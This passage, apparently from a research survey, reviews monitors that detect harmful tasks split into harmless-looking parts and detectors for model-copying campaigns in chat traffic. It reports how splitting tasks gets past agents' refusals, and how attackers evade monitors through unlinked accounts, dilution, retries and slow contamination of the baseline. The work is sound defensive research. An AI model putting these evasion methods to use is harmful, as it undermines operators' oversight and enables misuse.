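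To find the attacker, a monitor needs evidence about which answers end up with the same person. The harm its mistakes cause depends on how many honest users ask for the same parts of the task. Most tests of monitors use benign traffic that has little to do with the attacks, and their results are much more encouraging than those of the one experiment with thousands of honest requests for the same parts.

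### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, models that can use tools such as databases and email. The tasks take place in a simulated company, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The team wrote 101 templates by hand, each a chain in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and used software to turn them into concrete tasks. A language model then split each task into three to nine parts, six on average.

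To check that the parts looked harmless, the team showed three guard models each part on its own. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the parts benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. In a sample of 150 parts, each guard's labels matched human labels at least 94% of the time, so the guards were mostly right.

If flags were independent, a guard that flags 3% of parts would flag at least one part of a six-part task about 17% of the time. But DecompBench has no benign tasks for comparison, so it can't show whether the guard would flag harmful tasks more often than benign ones.

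In the main experiment, seven agents received each task whole and then in parts, with the conversation history cleared between parts. Six, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks, but refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of the split tasks. They completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 43% to 68% of the split ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks either way and completed 16% of the whole tasks and 32% of the split ones.

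When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of these failures, depending on the agent. A small model with its safety training removed refused nothing but completed none of the whole tasks, so the attacker gains something from using the stronger agents.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested no defences against split tasks, leaving them to future work. They also did not measure how often real employees make the same requests. A request can be harmless in itself and still be rare in ordinary traffic, and a monitor could use that rarity as a signal.

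### How monitors combine requests

The simplest stateful monitor rereads the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives, so the total amount of text it reads grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. A monitor can read less by keeping a running summary, which a language model updates after each request and consults when judging the next one.

A ledger instead records what each answer has supplied. If the operator knows that A, B and C together complete a harmful task, and the ledger already contains A and B, the monitor blocks the request for C. Clustering groups similar requests, possibly from many accounts, and a language model then examines any group that looks suspicious. This method doesn't need a list of harmful tasks.

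Each method needs a rule for which requests to consider together. If an attacker requests each part from a different account, and the operator cannot link the three accounts, a ledger for each account never holds more than one part. A single ledger for the whole service catches that attacker, but if three strangers happen to ask for A, B and C, it also blocks the third.

### Split tasks within one conversation

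Pramod and colleagues tested the easiest case, in which all the parts arrive in one conversation. Their benchmark of about 6,200 simulated agent records covers split tasks and prompt injections. It includes 1,164 harmful split tasks, half of them with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, and 583 benign multi-step tasks. The tasks come from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues.

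The team compared 17 monitor configurations. The table shows results for four of them on split tasks. All four use the language model Gemma 4, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of benign conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Attacks flagged | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
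| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model call selected | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Giving the monitor memory raised its detection rate from 78% to as much as 96%. The 78% is high for a monitor with no memory, probably because many of these tasks include a step that looks harmful by itself. In one example, the agent sends a phishing email long before it completes the attacker's final goal. These tasks are therefore easier to detect than A, B and C in the example above.

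The harm window runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that achieves the attacker's goal. Most flags outside this window came too early, often on preparatory steps that had not yet caused harm. Other results suggest that the monitors partly react to alarming subject matter, though an operator might still welcome an early flag on a real attack. The team made copies of the harmful conversations, changed so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

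An FPR of 10% is also far too high for blocking users. The figures in the last column are optimistic because the team chose its thresholds on the same benign conversations it used to measure the FPR. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered Gemma's figures there by about 12 percentage points on average. A single Gemma model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so real conversations could give different results.

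### Clustering across accounts

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an early monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations, though split tasks could still often get past it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues developed the idea further in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). They first built an attack in which a coordinating model splits a hacking task across several accounts. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack only about 20% of the time, at a setting where it caught nearly every task split within a single conversation.

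Their own monitor works in four steps:

1. A language model gives each new request a suspicion score, based on the conversation so far.
2. The system turns the conversation into a vector and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. The system escalates a request if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, or if the request's own score is fairly high.
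4. A language model reads the request together with the suspicious entries from other accounts, and decides whether they belong to one attack.

The second step saves time because the system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres rather than with every earlier request. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

To test the monitor, the team hid 50 attacks among benign records of agents that wrote software or used websites. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

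| Benign conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering caught about ten percentage points more attacks than the simpler monitor at a similar false positive rate (FPR). The simpler monitor did much better here than in the first comparison, so the gain is smaller than one might expect from the 20% figure. To catch 85% of attacks at the 100-to-1 ratio, clustering had to interrupt 4.3% of benign conversations, compared with 9.0% for the simpler monitor.

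Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows, and real services probably have far more than 100 benign conversations for each hostile one. Even at that ratio, an FPR of 1.47% means interrupting about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations that accompany 272 hostile ones. The team also did not include honest users who asked for the same parts as the attackers, so the test gives little evidence about the false alarms that are hardest to avoid.

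The monitor performed fairly well against six testers who knew how it worked and attacked successive versions for two months. It caught 82% of 644 sessions in which they tried to mislead the final judge with false evidence, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. It also caught repeated jailbreaks, because testers reused variants of the same prompt under different user names. The parts of an attack could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version checks several related clusters.

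### Detection from the text alone

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors requests without using account information, which is often unreliable. It turns every request into two vectors. The first comes from a model trained to place parts of the same harmful goal close together and benign requests further away. TwinGate blocks a request if this vector is close enough to that of any earlier request on the service. The second vector represents the request's literal meaning and is used to find near-repeats of earlier requests. These get the same decision as the earlier request, which keeps popular harmless questions from being blocked.

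The training and test data together contain about 8,700 harmful goals, 250,000 benign ones and 600,000 unrelated benign requests. In one test, TwinGate blocked at least one part of 77% of the harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. On average, the first block came at part 2.65, so the attacker usually received one or two answers first. An automated attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Attackers who reworded their requests succeeded 16% of the time, and those with full access to the monitor's parameters succeeded 18% of the time.

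An FPR of 0.2% per request is much lower than the rates above, though wrongful blocks would still add up for someone who sends many requests. The main uncertainty is again the benign data, which came from general collections of instructions, while the harmful parts came from safety benchmarks. TwinGate could therefore do well by learning which subjects are typical of attacks. An electrician's questions about wiring faults might resemble an arsonist's more than they resemble the benign requests in that dataset.

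### Honest requests for the same parts

The theorems on unlinked accounts come from a later study led by Bowen Sun, TwinGate's lead author. The study also includes experiments on what happens when honest users want the same parts of a task as attackers. Sun and colleagues began with 500 synthetic programming tasks in computer security, each with an unauthorized purpose. A task qualified only if two commercial models refused the whole task, the attacker's own model could not complete it alone, and a commercial model's answers to the separate parts produced a working program. They tested 491 of the tasks this way, and 262 qualified.

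The team then had language models write honest requests for each part, in different settings and styles. The team kept a request only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks in which every part had at least ten matched requests. These tasks need 365 distinct functions, which have 11,393 matched requests in total. To represent ordinary traffic, the dataset also includes 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from WildChat.

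In the main tests, Sun and colleagues rotated the attacker's role among all the requests for the same function, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising how they had written the attacks. They considered a policy usable only if it blocked at most 1% of matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. They set the thresholds on separate tasks, then tested ten policies, including one with no defence. The table shows results for 21 test tasks and for 23 tasks from families that were new to the defences. The attacker had one attempt at each part and succeeded if it obtained all of them.

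| Policy | Test tasks: attack success | Test tasks: matched requests blocked | New families: attack success | New families: matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on words and phrases | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
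| Running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Ledger kept by a language model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger based on known functions | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Ledger with perfect recognition | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

All ten stayed within the limit for unrelated requests, but none reduced attack success below 97.6% while meeting both limits. The running summary stopped nearly all attacks on the new families only because it blocked almost two-thirds of the honest requests for the same functions.

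Five of the eight scoring methods distinguished requests for the protected functions from unrelated traffic with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but the methods could not distinguish the attacker's requests from other requests for the same functions. Some initially appeared to do so almost perfectly, but only because all the matched requests began with the same 162 characters. When the researchers removed that passage, the AUROCs fell to about 0.5.

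These results are weak evidence against well-built versions of the monitors. The judge models had only 2 billion parameters and read just the first 400 characters of each request. Matched requests were typically over 6,000 characters long, so the judges almost never reached the part that stated what the user wanted. The adapted TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens, but it still blocked nothing within the limits after the researchers fixed this. A larger judge, with 35 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.76 when asked whether a small set of requests completed a harmful task. To catch every set that did, it would have had to flag 48% of the other sets.

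The ledger with perfect recognition provides stronger evidence because it identified exactly which function each request sought. A single ledger for the whole service stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests. When each account had its own ledger, no honest requests were blocked, but no attacks were stopped either, because the attacker's accounts could not be linked. Even an ideal policy that refused only the least popular part of each task would have to block 17.5% of the matched requests in the full dataset to stop every attack. By the team's formula, if that policy stayed within the 1% limit, at least about 94% of attacks would succeed.

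### How much depends on the 1% limit

The limit applies only to honest users who want one of the protected functions. In two of the team's replays, these users' requests made up 5% and 0.06% of all honest traffic. Blocking a quarter of them would block about 1.3% and 0.016% of all honest requests, respectively. An operator might accept the second figure, although the refusals would all affect the same small group, such as professional security testers. The operator would also need a complete list of harmful tasks and near-perfect recognition of their parts, both of which the privileged ledger was given.

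The practical monitors are also more useful when there are fewer honest requests for the same parts. When the new task families had only one matched honest request for each of the attacker's, the running summary reduced attack success to 40% within both limits. With about 12 matched requests for each of the attacker's, no policy within the limits reduced it below 99%. The ratio on a real service is unknown because public chat logs do not show which accounts belong together or who combines the answers. Sun and colleagues present their tasks as a test of the mechanism, not an estimate of how common such attacks are.

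Retries quickly erased the remaining gains. With five attempts at each part, attack success against the running summary rose from 40% to 84%. In a check that the benchmark could register a successful defence, the classifier and the ledger based on known functions held attack success to 9% and 0% on the first attempt, but one retry raised both to 99%. A program that learned only from which requests the service allowed or blocked had a median success rate of 99.4% across many simulated settings, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never changed its approach.

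### Evidence from outside the requests

For comparison, the team simulated a monitor that knew who would receive each answer. It stopped every attack and blocked no honest requests. No operator has that information, but even an approximation of it should help.

Stable identities would make the largest measured difference. If only the attacker used new accounts, a monitor with perfect recognition could stop every first attempt by blocking 0.8% of matched requests, compared with 17.5% if everyone used new accounts. If the attacker retries, the lowest attack success rate possible within the 1% limit rises to 37% after two attempts at each part and 92% after sixteen.

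Identity checks work best when new accounts are expensive or slow to obtain. An attacker who splits a harmful task into three parts and tries each part five times could use up to fifteen accounts, while an honest customer needs only one. If each account required a fee, a waiting period or a verified credential, the attacker would have to meet that requirement up to fifteen times. Some credentials can prove that a person is entitled to an account without revealing their identity, which would reduce the loss of privacy.

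Operators could also check what a user is authorized to do with the answer. For example, they could reserve certain security functions for testers who have the system owner's permission. An attacker could still ask for A, B and C from three accounts, but would need permission for each. Honest students and independent researchers would find it harder to get the same help, because they often have no organisation to vouch for them.

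## Finding copying campaigns in logs of real chat traffic

Copying a model takes thousands of answers, and almost any good ones will do, whereas someone splitting up a harmful task needs a few particular answers. A filter that checks the queries of such a distillation campaign one at a time will find no grounds to flag them. But monitoring the traffic as a whole may reveal that a subject such as mathematics takes up an unusual share of the week's queries, or that fifty accounts have shifted towards it together.

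Two 2026 studies of such monitors had results that seem to conflict. A statistical test flagged 0.3% of benign traffic samples in one study, while a version of the same test flagged 11.6% in the other. The studies differ most in what they treated as ordinary traffic.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two batches of queries differ as a whole. An embedding model first turns each query into a vector, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. A function called a kernel, *k*, then gives every pair of queries a similarity, which is close to 1 for near-identical queries and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For a batch of *m* queries *x* and a batch of *n* queries *y*, the usual estimate is

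MMD² = Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) / (*m*(*m* − 1)) + Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / (*n*(*n* − 1)) − 2 Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / (*mn*),

where the first two sums leave out each query's comparison with itself. These two terms are the average similarities within each batch, and the last is twice the average similarity between the batches. If both batches come from the same traffic, queries from different batches are about as similar as queries from the same batch, and the terms roughly cancel. The name comes from an equivalent definition, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives: MMD is the largest gap between two groups' averages that any function from a certain class can produce.

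Suppose the kernel is 1 for two queries on the same topic and 0 otherwise, and that ordinary traffic is 50% cooking, 40% travel and 10% mathematics. Two random ordinary queries share a topic with probability 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. An attacker's queries are all about mathematics, so they always share a topic with each other, and share one with a random ordinary query with probability 0.1. MMD² is therefore 0.42 + 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.22.

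If the attacker sends only a tenth of the queries in a batch and ordinary users send the rest, the topics make up 45%, 36% and 19% of the batch, and MMD² is only 0.0122, a hundredth of the earlier value. In general, when a share ρ of the batch is hostile, MMD² is ρ² times its value for a fully hostile batch, so halving the attacker's share quarters MMD². A monitor can compensate by using larger batches, because the chance error in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to batch size.

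### A detector that learns only from benign traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, built a detector on MMD that needs no examples of attacks. It judges a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or many, in four steps:

1. It collects past benign queries as a reference and embeds them.
2. It draws 1,000 pairs of batches from this reference, computes MMD² for each pair, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile.
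3. It compares each new window with 20 benign batches of the same size and averages the 20 results.
4. It flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

The team tested the detector on fourteen combinations of attack and benign queries, at five levels of hostile traffic, and tested six other methods the same way. The table includes two of those six: PRADA, an older method for watching single accounts, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the queries lie on average from the centre of benign traffic.

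| Method | Benign windows flagged | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | 50% hostile | 100% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

MMD detected every window in which at least a quarter of the queries were hostile, and it raised far fewer false alarms than the other methods. Mahalanobis distance did better when only 5% of the queries were hostile, but it also flagged one benign window in seven.

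A threshold at the 95th percentile would normally produce an FPR of about 5%. The measured rate is lower, probably because each calibration score comes from one comparison, while each test score is the average of 20 comparisons and so varies less. When Liu and colleagues compared each window with a single benign batch, the FPR rose to 5.3%.

The detection rate also varied widely around its 59% average at a hostile share of 5%. The detector caught all such windows when the attack wrapped its questions in a fixed template, but only 4% when the attack used text from Wikipedia and the benign queries were reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. On five of the fourteen combinations, increasing the window size from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate at a 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%.

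### Why PRADA does badly on text

*PRADA* (2018) was designed to protect image classifiers from attackers who send a few natural images and then many synthetic ones derived from them. For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same account that the classifier put in the same class. An honest user's distances roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker controls how far each synthetic image lies from earlier ones, which produces spikes at certain distances. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes, and raises an alarm if the statistic is too low.

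On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, the threshold that caught all four attacks also produced many false alarms when an honest client sent series of photographs of the same sign, as an approaching car would.

*D-ADD* (2025) notes that the method assumes a malicious account mixes queries from clearly different sources. But someone copying a language model can take every question from one natural dataset. When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA's original procedure to text, it flagged 51.6% of benign query streams and 49.0% of hostile ones, no better than chance.

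The version in the table flags a window if its distances are unusual in either direction, and its detection rate is erratic. For one combination of queries, it caught 69% of windows at a hostile share of 25%, none at 50% and all at 100%. As the share grew, the statistic evidently moved out of the normal range, back through it and out again.

### Ordinary users also cluster

In October 2026, Khilar tested monitors on real weeks of WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, and counted each scrambled internet address as one account. This is an approximation because several people may share an address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats results about individual WildChat users with caution.

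Khilar developed the monitor on 56 weeks of data, from April 2023 to April 2024, and used the last 24 weeks for testing. Repeatedly adjusting a design to the same weeks tends to make its results look too good, so Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to the start of September 2024, that had not influenced the design.

For each test, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 that belonged to one campaign. Together, the campaign accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each sent about 33, as many as a typical user, so volume did not reveal any of them. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

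A monitor that compares accounts will also flag honest groups, such as classes with the same homework. Khilar calls their resemblance benign coordination. People don't have to know each other to send similar prompts. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations where people wrote prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhao and colleagues found 531 addresses in WildChat that had used the same widely shared jailbreak prompt.

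If the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, a campaign is detectable only if it scores above the threshold that the most distinctive honest group reaches in 1% of weeks. This threshold depends only on benign traffic, so the operator can measure it without having seen an attack.

### Accounts that deviate in the same direction

Khilar's monitor summarises each account's queries as a vector that records which topics the account repeatedly asks about. It then subtracts the average for the previous four weeks of traffic and rescales the result, so that an account does not look unusual merely for asking about popular topics.

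The monitor then compares the deviations of every pair of accounts. Suppose each deviation has only two coordinates, extra mathematics and extra cooking. Two campaign accounts are at (4, 0), and an honest user who asks only about cooking is at (0, 6). The basic version of the monitor takes the dot product of the vectors. The honest user's vector has a product of 36 with itself, while the two campaign vectors have a product of 16 with each other, so the honest user stands out most. If the attacker mixes ordinary questions into the campaign, the two accounts move to (2, 0) and their product drops to 4.

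A second version, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, ignores each account's comparison with itself and uses cosine similarity for the rest. The two campaign accounts then have a similarity of 1 whether or not the attacker dilutes their queries, and the cook has a similarity of 0 to both. This version also removes any shift that all accounts share, such as a week when everybody asks about an election. Dilution still helps the attacker somewhat in practice, because chance affects the direction of a small deviation more.

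Each version uses these comparisons to select the group of accounts with the strongest common pattern, then scores that group. The score is high if the group concentrates on a broad topic without sending near-copies of the same text. The monitor calculates the same score for whole past weeks and sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. Khilar warns against simulating benign weeks by shuffling queries or accounts, because shuffling removes the benign coordination that the threshold has to allow for.

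### Results on the development and untouched weeks

The table shows how often the two versions caught each type of campaign. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm when the campaign was present and didn't when it was absent. The dataset-like campaign sent mathematics problems from a public training set. The diluted campaign mixed equal numbers of these problems and real users' prompts. The least detectable campaign used only real users' prompts but included more mathematics than usual. The square-root law limits the yield of this last kind of campaign.

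| Traffic | Basic: development | Directional: development | Basic: untouched | Directional: untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-like campaign | 79–93% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Diluted campaign | 21% | 44–48% | 0% | 50–57% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts | 79–82% | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 0.7% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

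The directional version's results held up on the untouched weeks, which is good evidence that it can find a large, concentrated campaign even after dilution. It caught 89% of diluted campaigns with a different embedding model and 96% when it examined every account with at least five queries a week. The basic version caught no diluted campaigns on the untouched weeks.

The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look. Khilar tested 960 benign samples from the 24 development weeks, and the directional version flagged none. But samples from the same week share trends and unusual users, so they amount to only 24 independent weeks of evidence, and the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Only two or three of the 17 untouched weeks had any false alarms. Khilar advises operators to expect about twice the intended false-alarm rate.

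The least detectable campaign is another case where a high AUROC may mean little. The directional version ranked it above benign weeks with an AUROC of 0.97 but caught it only 4% of the time. The high AUROC is also partly an artefact, because Khilar assembled the campaign's accounts from many different people's prompts, which made them less focused than any real user. Accounts built the same way from random prompts, with no campaign behind them, had an AUROC of 0.88.

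An operator also has to work out what an alarm means, because the monitor flagged the benchmarking customer in the table about as often as it flagged an attacker collecting training data. This customer sent questions from GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, to measure how well the model answered them. When the customer used three accounts instead of ten, the directional version of the monitor raised an alarm 34% of the time. A benchmark covering many subjects set off the basic version in only 2% to 7% of development weeks.

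Khilar designed the score on the theory that generated training questions cover a topic without repeating themselves, but the results contradicted this. Human-written problems set off the basic version more often than generated ones did (94% against 79%), and repeating questions exactly reduced detection only from 79% to 73%. So the monitor detects a group of accounts moving together towards a topic that other users rarely ask about, whatever the reason. The operator can often learn the reason by contacting the customer, so an alarm is suitable grounds for a review but not for a ban.

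A review would also have to look for campaign accounts that the alarm missed. When the basic version raised an alarm on the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

### Why the false-alarm rates differ

Khilar also ran an MMD test, modelled on Liu and colleagues' detector, on the 24 development weeks. Its thresholds were meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. An operator who ran the test once a week would get about six false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

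The most likely explanation is how the two studies built their benign windows. Liu and colleagues split each benign dataset at random into a reference and a test portion and drew their windows from the test portion, so the windows had the same mix of topics as the reference, apart from chance differences. Thirteen of the fourteen combinations used collections such as film reviews, news articles and reading-comprehension questions. The other used only the medical questions from WildChat.

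Khilar compared each week's traffic with that of earlier weeks. Real traffic changes as events come and go, new users arrive and a few people send hundreds of similar requests. MMD measures any difference between two batches, so it responds to these changes as readily as to an attack. It detected differences from past traffic in both studies, but those differences were a good sign of an attack only in the first.

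The studies also used different embedding models, kernels and batch sizes, so they did not test exactly the same detector. But methods other than MMD had the same problem. On the same weeks, a test of the busiest accounts' share of traffic had a false-alarm rate of 14.2%, and most other methods had rates between 3% and 8%. The basic version of Khilar's monitor stayed at 0.7%, probably because its score compares broad and narrow concentration within one group, so changes that affect both largely cancel.

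MMD also caught fewer attacks in weeks of real traffic. It detected 60% of the dataset-like campaigns, although the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each sample. With a threshold set in hindsight for a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, it would have caught 58%, compared with 80% for the basic version. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that benign traffic may drift and recommend regular recalibration. But Khilar already updated the thresholds using the preceding eight weeks, so recalibration alone did not solve the problem.

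Operators cannot simply adopt Khilar's figures either, because coordination among benign accounts varies. Khilar measured this by comparing the strongest common pattern among real accounts with the strongest pattern left after shuffling their queries. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong in the development weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the untouched weeks. Because this ratio nearly doubled within one public log, operators need to measure coordination regularly on their own traffic.

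### When the campaign is part of the baseline

All these monitors learn from traffic that is presumed benign. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when that traffic already contains hostile queries. The table shows the share of windows flagged.

| Hostile share of the reference | Benign windows | 5% hostile windows | 10% hostile windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
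| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern follows from the formula for MMD. If the reference has a hostile share *c* and the window has a hostile share ρ, the signal is proportional to (ρ − *c*)². Only the size of the gap matters, so the detector flags about 60% of windows when the gap is five percentage points in either direction. With a reference that is 5% hostile, it passes windows that are also 5% hostile and raises alarms on clean traffic.

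A campaign could contaminate the baseline by growing slowly while the monitor is learning. In Khilar's tests on the untouched weeks, slow growth over eight weeks cut the detection rate from 98% to 32% for the directional version and from 80% to 2% for the basic version. A longer history helps little because the threshold depends on the most extreme 1% of past scores, which can all come from a few contaminated weeks.

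Khilar regards this as the most serious threat to every detector in the study, and suggests keeping an old, fixed reference alongside the current one and investigating if the two thresholds drift apart. In one test on the development weeks, a fixed reference raised detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 5.2%.

### What staying hidden costs the attacker

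An attacker who avoids detection by sending less useful queries learns less from the answers. To measure this, Khilar trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would collect. The model initially solved 3.5% of GSM8K problems. The table shows its improvement after 3,000 queries.

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the full gain | Detection by the directional version |
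|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-like | 10.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Diluted | 7.6 | 73% | 50–57% |
| Problems reworded to resemble users' prompts | 4.4 | 42% | Evaded every detector |
| Least detectable | 2.2 | 21% | 4% |

Campaigns that evaded every detector kept at most 42% of the gain. In each case, the attacker ran short of prompts that were both useful for training and similar to what real users write. Most of the reworded problems were still recognisable, and only 7.9% passed as users' own prompts in a separate test.

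The 42% figure comes from only one small model, one benchmark and two training runs. The answers came from existing datasets and logs instead of a live model. Khilar scored the model on 400 problems, so a 4.4-point gain is about 18 more correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did the rewording, and a stronger one would probably imitate users better.

Hiding can also leave the attacker's gain intact if its model already has the underlying skill. A different small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from only 100 mathematics queries and no more from 900, apparently because it needed only to learn the expected form of the answers. Diluted campaigns worked just as well, so the attacker could stay hidden by sending very few queries without reducing the gain. A relay that forwards its customers' requests also has plenty of natural prompts, and law matching may make it impossible to detect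 from its queries alone, though Khilar did not simulate a relay.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller drop in the copied model's accuracy in a separate experiment on classifying film reviews. When attackers chose queries that looked more like benign traffic, accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. With hostile queries making up 5% of the window, the detection rate fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%. MMD still caught every attack when the hostile share was at least 10%.

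Detection can also come too late to prevent much of the copying. At 1,640 queries a week, the dataset-like campaign had gained 8.8 points by the time the first weekly alarm caught it. With a stricter procedure that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, detection took three weeks for the basic version, and the gain had reached 12.7 points by then.

### Fifty accounts among many thousands

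The good results all come from small samples, in which the campaign made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. When Khilar tested shares between 0.4% and 2.5%, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping its false alarms near the intended rate.

To find out why, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into larger groups and chose each threshold in hindsight to give a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table includes a third version of the monitor, which scores up to 20 groups of similar accounts instead of only the most prominent one.

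| Accounts | Campaign's share | Directional: dataset-like | Several groups: dataset-like | Several groups: diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

When Khilar gave the basic version the campaign's 50 accounts to score, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size, so the campaign could still be distinguished from ordinary users. But in a larger population, some groups of honest users have more in common than the campaign's accounts do, so a monitor that examines only the most prominent group picks the wrong accounts.

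Scoring several groups solves that problem, but each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm. With the best threshold an operator could have chosen in advance, this version had a false-alarm rate of 5% in groups of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts and caught only 3% to 10% of diluted campaigns. Detection is probably harder on real services, because the test combined accounts from different weeks, which removes much of the benign coordination that arises when people respond to the same events.

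The monitor is much more useful when other evidence has already exposed part of the campaign. Given 30% of the campaign's accounts, the directional comparison found 96% to 100% of the full set in groups of 2,500 to 10,000. However, Khilar assumed that the operator knew how many accounts to look for.

Timing can also extend a partial list of accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses the times at which requests arrive and answers finish. When a few programs send requests through many accounts, the accounts tend to take turns, because a program often waits for one answer before sending the next request. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four of the arrangements tested. For several others, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.81. Some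 campaigns have the same timing as legitimate automated jobs, so no timing test can detect them.

The four arrangements that the method recognised best included a legitimate company spreading its work over ten accounts. An operator would need to know who the customer is, or what happens to the answers, to tell that company apart from someone copying the model.

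## What operators of deployed models have reported

An operator that suspects a group of accounts can check payment records, network addresses and the answers its model gave. Researchers who work from public chat logs have almost none of this information. Operators also see real attacks, but they can count only the ones they catch. If a company bans 100 accounts for copying its model, its detection rate could be 99% or 1%, depending on how many others it missed.

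Companies also select which cases to publish. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts on which it had enough detail. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the most notable and novel cases. Such reports are good evidence of which signals can expose an attacker, but they don't show how often those signals work.

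### The first Constitutional Classifiers

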